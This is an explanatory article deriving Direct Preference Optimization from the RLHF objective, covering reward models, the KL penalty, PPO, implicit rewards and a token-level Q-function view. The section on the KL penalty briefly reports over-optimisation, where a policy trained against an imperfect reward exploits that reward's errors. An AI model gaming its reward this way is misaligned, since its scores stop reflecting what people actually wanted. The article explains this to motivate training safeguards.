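# Direct Preference Optimization and RLHF: is training a language model as its own reward model reinforcement learning?

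## Background: how RLHF trains a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses, where a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023 as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm "RL-free", but its subtitle mentions a reward model, and reinforcement learning maximises reward. Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is hard to discuss without knowing what RLHF does.

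In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. A language model is already a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Nobody has a formula that scores the quality of a summary or a piece of advice, so RLHF computes the reward with a formula fitted to human judgments.

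Researchers were training agents on human ratings and rankings by the early 2010s, before large language models, but mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and the researchers trained a network to infer a reward from those choices. The agents learned from that reward, although people had judged less than 1% of their behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, for continuing stories in a given style and for summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Labellers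 preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT made RLHF widely known at the end of that year.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

InstructGPT is an example of the standard pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then starts from one copy of the resulting model and penalizes it for diverging from a second, frozen copy, called the reference model.

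The second stage collects comparisons between responses, because demonstrations are expensive and a person who could not write an excellent answer can often still recognise the better of two. Asking for a score out of ten works less well. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair goes into the dataset as a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

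These labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

### The explicit reward model

To turn noisy choices into scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

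$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller who sees prompt $x$ prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number that rates the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. If the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

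The explicit reward model is a separate network, with weights $\phi$, that learns to produce these numbers. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. This is a maximum-likelihood fit: it looks for the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. It is also ordinary binary classification, with the label "which of the two won". If the network puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.31; if it puts the preferred response 1 point behind, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the network has the wrong way round.

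The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when the policy had 175 billion parameters, partly because training reward models of the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate, so much higher accuracy was probably not possible.

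Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), lists this among the basic properties of the model. Engineers set the level by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted its rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. The derivation of DPO depends on this freedom to add a constant.

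Bradley-Terry is still a strong assumption. It gives each response one score, as if all labellers shared a single scale of quality, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the fitted reward. It also implies that the chance of a labeller preferring the lower-scored response approaches zero as the gap between the scores grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the gap.

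### The objective and the KL penalty

Training the policy only to maximize the reward model's score in the third stage would be risky, because the reward model was trained on a small range of text and is unreliable outside it. Ziegler and colleagues studied this problem with an artificial reward, a classifier's estimate of whether a text was a positive review. The further they let the policy move from the original model, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

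RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the language model being trained, with weights $\theta$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model; $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of training prompts; and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy writes the response. The first term is the average score of those responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It equals the average, over responses that the policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The positive number $\beta$ sets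 how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

Because both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward and maximise $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the response loses 0.23 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means people prefer the higher-scoring of two responses about 56% of the time. If $\beta$ were 1, the response would lose 2.3 points, and a gap of that size corresponds to about 91%.

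Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several reasons. It keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid, and it rewards variety. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because labellers were asked to judge only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent. Ouyang and colleagues give the first of these reasons. They describe the problem as over-optimisation, in which a policy trained too hard against an imperfect reward ends up exploiting the reward's errors.

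### Why the reward needs a detour

Neural networks are normally trained by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Each weight is then moved slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This works directly for the reward model because the responses are fixed text and the loss varies smoothly with the weights.

In the third stage, the policy generates a response by sampling one token at a time from the probabilities the network outputs. A tiny change in the weights shifts these probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to a different one. Because sampling is not differentiable, backpropagation cannot pass from the reward model's score through the sampled tokens to the policy's weights.

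The average score over all possible responses does vary smoothly, so in principle one could differentiate it, but there are too many responses to add up. For the style task, the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ continuations of a single prompt.

Policy-gradient methods get round the obstacle with an identity from calculus. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

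$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right side is again an average over the policy's responses, so a modest sample gives an estimate of it. The reward now appears only as a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiated. Only the log-probability of an existing text does, and backpropagation handles that easily. The model writes responses, and training then raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly, in proportion to the score.

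### One step of PPO

The estimate is noisy, so a large step based on it can make the policy much worse. Early RLHF systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and video games.

A PPO step on a language model begins with the current policy generating a response to each prompt in a batch. The explicit reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model computes the probability of the same text, which is used to calculate the KL penalty.

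The algorithm then estimates how much better or worse than expected each response turned out. Another network, the value function, predicts the eventual reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value function predicts 0.9 and the response earns 1.4 after the penalty, the advantage is +0.5 and the update should make the response more likely. A response that earns 0.6 has an advantage of −0.3 and should become less likely, even though its reward was positive. Subtracting the prediction makes the update far less noisy without changing its average direction, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. PPO computes a separate advantage for every token, so it can treat a good opening differently from a bad ending.

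Last comes the update, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the token at position $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.12, which removes the incentive to raise it further based on this one batch. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the full penalty for changes in the wrong direction. After a few passes over the batch, the algorithm discards it and the policy generates new responses.

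In the original PPO experiments, clipping with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 raised the average score on seven simulated robotics tasks to 0.82, from −0.39 with no limit on policy updates. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The policies were tiny networks, so these numbers do not carry over to language models.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but relative to different models. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, so over thousands of batches it could still move far from where it started. The KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training.

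This requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The policy must also keep generating text throughout training, which is slow. Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF complex and often unstable, and set out to remove most of these requirements.

### On-policy, offline and bandit

Much of the argument about DPO depends on where training data come from. Data are on-policy if the current version of the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model or a person. Training is online if new data keep arriving while it runs, and offline if it uses only data collected beforehand.

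PPO is an on-policy algorithm, though not strictly. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so after the first update the policy differed slightly from the one that generated the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this difference. The original form of DPO is offline, and it trains on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the model during training.

RLHF can be partly offline because it uses both generated responses and human labels. In the offline version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues collected all labels on text from the original model, fitted the reward model once, and then ran PPO. The policy kept generating new responses, but no one labelled them. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on the policy's output as it changed, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries from the policy trained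 with online labels 71% of the time, but online labels made no visible difference on the style tasks. InstructGPT was between the two, since most of its comparisons used text from supervised models and some used text from PPO policies.

The remaining term is "contextual bandit", the one-step case of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines. In RLHF, the context is a prompt, the action is an entire response, and the reward is the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment in these terms.

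One can equally treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. Their implementation partly did this, since it applied the KL penalty at each token, but the reward model gave only one score, at the end of the response.

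## How DPO turns the RLHF objective into a classification loss

The objective that PPO optimizes by trial and error has an exact solution that fits on one line. Researchers knew this solution before DPO but could not compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the best policy, then fitted that expression to labellers' comparisons, so that learning the reward and training the policy became one step.

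To check each stage of the argument on a small example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the most likely response has the lowest reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer C to A about 55% of the time, and B to A or C to B about 52.5% of the time. The KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper.

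### The best policy for a given reward

If the policy can treat each prompt separately, one can solve the RLHF objective one prompt at a time. For a single prompt $x$ and reward $r$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] \;=\; -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

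Factoring out $-\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ merges the two terms into one logarithm on the right side. The average there looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. That expression is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. It isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. In the example they are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.79.

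Dividing by the total fixes this. The total is the partition function,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the reweighted reference model, once divided by it, becomes a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the objective for the prompt equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

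The partition function depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy. According to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), this identity requires the policies and the reference model to give positive probability to the same responses, and $Z$ to be finite.

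For the three responses, the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Optimal probability | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −0.103 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.097 |

The reference model has an average reward of 0.07 and no penalty. A policy that always wrote C would have a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.04, which is lower than the reference model's 0.07. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.135 and a penalty of 0.032. Its total of 0.103 equals $\beta\log Z$, the maximum of the objective.

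The weight $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves for a given reward. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to where they started. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy would produce C more than 99.9% of the time. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal odds of C over A are much higher than the labellers' odds, which are only 1.22 to 1. This is because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 7.4, so the odds of C over A rise from 0.4 to almost 3.

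Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived the same formula a year before DPO, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and interpreted it as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In this interpretation, the RLHF objective describes a target distribution, and PPO is one way to approximate it. They also questioned whether reinforcement learning was the right framework for fine-tuning language models, since without the penalty the ideal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

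Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical because it means adding up a term for every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula for the target hard to use directly.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

The formula for $\pi^*$ takes a reward and returns a policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward reverses it:

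$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last column of the table contains the first term on the right, with entries −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Adding the constant $\beta\log Z = 0.103$ to each entry gives the rewards, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Because the same constant is added to all three, consecutive entries differ by 0.1, just as the rewards do. Someone who knew only the two sets of probabilities could therefore recover every difference between rewards, but not their absolute level.

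Any policy can take the place of $\pi^*$ in that first term. For a language model $\pi_\theta$, whether trained well, badly or not at all, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward measures how much the probability of a response has changed relative to the reference model. A response whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01 has an implicit reward of 0.23, while one whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 has only 0.018, although the policy generates the second one 60 times as often.

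In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same relation in terms of odds. The log-odds between two responses under the optimal policy equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. For C against A, that is −0.92 plus 2, or 1.08. If the reference model had given C a lower probability relative to A, the optimal policy could still favour A despite C's higher reward. Yang and colleagues use this possibility to argue that DPO matches RLHF only under certain conditions.

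### How the partition function cancels

The reward formula still contains $Z$, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards include the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

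For C against A, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.097 - (-0.103) = 0.2$, and $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.55, the rate at which labellers prefer C. The formula predicts human choices from the probabilities of two language models and contains no reward function or sum over all responses.

The optimal policy is still unknown, so the last step replaces it with a model $\pi_\theta$ whose weights can change, and looks for the weights that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

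$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's output. For each pair, it uses the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of an existing text, so training skips the sampling step that blocks backpropagation in RLHF, and ordinary gradient descent works. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand halves peak memory use.

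The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^r$, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, until all the responses are ranked. Each choice compares responses to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels each time.

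With enough representative labels, minimising this loss leads to the optimal policy. Suppose many labellers compare C with A, and 55% choose C. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693 whichever response a labeller chose. When C's implicit reward is 0.2 higher than A's, the loss is 0.598 on labels that chose C and 0.798 on those that chose A. The average is 0.688, the lowest possible. A difference of 2 would reduce the loss to 0.127 on labels that chose C but raise it to 2.127 on those that chose A, for an average above 1. Disagreement among labellers therefore keeps the policy from moving too far. If all three pairs have plentiful labels in the right proportions, only the policy in the table, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, minimises the loss.

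That result requires the dataset to contain both possible labels for the same pair. When a pair has only one label, a larger lead always lowers the loss on it, so no finite lead minimises that loss. This is one reason the equivalence between DPO and RLHF needs careful conditions.

### Which rewards the policy can express

Rafailov and colleagues show that using log-ratios as rewards loses no generality, even though an explicit reward model can output any numbers. They sort reward functions into groups, calling two equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For three responses to the same prompt, rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are equivalent to 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not to 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

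Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between rewards. They also have the same optimal policy. In the example, adding 5 to every reward multiplies both $Z$ and each $e^{r/\beta}$ by $e^{50}$, so the probabilities don't change. RLHF therefore needs only to find the right group of equivalent rewards.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that every group contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The proof subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from an arbitrary reward $r$. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same group as $r$. By the reversed formula, the new reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

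Each group contains exactly one such reward. If there were two, they would differ by some $f(x)$, and one's policy would equal the other's multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and $f(x)$ is zero. In the example, DPO selects the reward with values −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097, which is the only member of its group whose partition function equals 1.

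RLHF conventionally sets the score of human-written answers to zero, which also picks one reward function from the group. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this baseline as a rough single-sample estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$. They describe this term as a kind of value function for the reference model, and DPO's reward already has it subtracted.

The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Language models meet the second condition, at least before any truncation of their outputs, because their final layer gives every token a positive probability. The derivation also makes a much stronger assumption, that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy "tabular", meaning that it stores a separate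 adjustable probability for each response to each prompt.

A neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, and changing a weight to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that the implicit rewards such a network can express form a small subset of all rewards. If the true reward falls outside that subset, DPO selects the closest one inside it, where closeness depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses. The theorem holds for the three-response example if the policy can adjust all three probabilities freely, but it is an idealisation for a real language model.

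### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to a pair. Write $u$ for the lead of the preferred response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out when one differentiates $u$ itself, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

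The second bracket sets the direction of the update, so gradient descent raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which Lambert labels "how wrong" in *Lecture 6*. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the weight falls to about 0.12 and the pair has little further influence. If it is 2 lower, the weight is 0.88.

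With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20, so the odds between the responses must change by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The change per token can still be small. If each response has 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the preferred response by about 10% and lower that of every token in the rejected one by about 10%. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-ratios need to differ by only 4 to give the same lead.

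The reference model appears in this gradient only inside the weight on each pair. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the KL constraint enters the DPO loss implicitly, through the reference model. DPO never calculates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model or subtracts a penalty for it. The weight on a pair shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model in the direction of that pair's label.

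Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when". They took this as evidence that the weight matters. A plausible reason is that a log-probability can fall without limit, so a loss that rewards every further fall at a constant rate has no natural stopping point. The baseline's loss also omits the reference model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of measuring change against a fixed model.

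The DPO gradient resembles that of policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which also multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by a weight. In those methods, the weight comes from the reward, and the response is sampled from the current policy. DPO instead takes both responses from the dataset and computes the weight from the policy's error on the pair, making it positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one.

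Because the loss depends only on the lead, it does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. Even at the exact optimum, the probability of response B falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, although labellers prefer it to A. This happens because C is better still, and C's gain in probability comes from both. Larger falls in real training runs, known as likelihood displacement, are harder to justify.

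### What "secretly a reward model" asserts

The title of the DPO paper claims that one network both fits the labellers' comparisons, as a reward model does, and is the optimal policy for the reward it has fitted. Lambert writes that people often misunderstand DPO as training only a policy, when "DPO is learning a reward model at its core". In his lecture, he describes the reward model and the optimal policy as two views of the same object.

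The second part of the claim holds for any language model, trained or not. Substituting a policy's implicit reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels the reference probabilities, makes $Z$ equal to 1, and gives back the same policy. The untrained model is optimal for an implicit reward of zero everywhere. If all the labels in a dataset were swapped, DPO would produce the optimal policy for a reward that ranks bad answers above good ones. A DPO-trained model is useful as a reward model because of the first part of the claim, its fit to the comparisons, and how good that fit is on new responses is an empirical question.

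This affects what it means to say that DPO maximises reward. PPO holds the explicit reward model fixed while the policy changes, so its objective can rise during training. In DPO, the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* cautions, about a related method, that the identity between policy and reward does not imply that training maximises a fixed reward. Measured by its own implicit reward, every policy scores exactly zero on the RLHF objective, because its average implicit reward equals the KL penalty it pays. In the example, both are zero at the start of training and 0.032 at the end. DPO training lowers the classification loss, and the RLHF objective rises only when the policy is scored with the true rewards, from 0.07 to 0.103.

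The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns a variable called "rewards", which contains the implicit rewards of the responses in the batch. Developers can track these values during training, but they don't affect the update because the code detaches them from the gradient calculation. The code calculates the loss directly from the same log-probabilities it uses to calculate the rewards.

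The phrase also leaves out a large part of RLHF, which is generating responses from the policy during training and scoring them with a reward model. DPO does neither, and it needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline in which the reference model generates response pairs before training and people label them, but they expect most users to take public datasets whose responses came from some other model. When that model isn't available, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the responses.

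DPO doesn't train on responses sampled from the policy, so it can leave some of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the dataset in the example compares only A and B. The loss then depends only on the odds between those two, and it is equally low whether the policy writes C almost never or almost always. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons would also lack data on C, so its score for C would be an extrapolation. But PPO would apply that score whenever the policy wrote C, and would penalize the policy through the KL term if C became too common, while DPO would do neither.

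## A second derivation, token by token: the language model as a Q-function

The DPO paper derives its loss for a contextual bandit, treating a whole response as one action, whereas PPO computes an advantage for every token. The bandit derivation therefore gives no reason to expect a DPO-trained model to learn which parts of a response made it better or worse. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from the token-level problem, in which each token is an action.

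### The token-level decision process

A Markov decision process describes a sequential problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it just appends that token to the text. An episode starts with a prompt and ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. The text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and the possible states form a tree with the prompt at its root.

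Each token can now have its own reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses by the sums of their token rewards. Standard RLHF is the special case in which every token except the last has a reward of zero.

The KL penalty also splits into two terms for each token. The first adds $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ to the token's reward, which favours tokens with high probability under the reference model. The second adds $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. Reinforcement learning with this entropy bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and the form of its optimal policy was known long before DPO.

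### Soft values and the Bellman equation

That solution uses two functions. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from choosing token $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with the reference term and later entropy bonuses included. The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ gives the value of a state before the policy has chosen a token:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

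This value is "soft" because it replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An ordinary maximum would give the state a value of 1.0, and the policy would always choose the first token. The soft value is 1.03, and the policy chooses the first token 73% of the time.

The formula for $\pi^*$ is a softmax, the function a language model uses to turn its raw outputs, called logits, into token probabilities. A language model is therefore the optimal policy for Q-values equal to its logits multiplied by $\beta$.

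The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

After the final token there is nothing left to earn, so $V^*$ is zero there.

### How the sum telescopes

The bandit derivation solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward. The token-level derivation does the same with the Bellman equation. Moving the reward to one side, and replacing $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ with $V^*(s_t)+\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$, gives

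$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Adding this up over a response of $T$ tokens cancels almost all the values. The value of the state after the first token, for example, appears with a minus sign in the first token's reward and a plus sign in the second's. Only the value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

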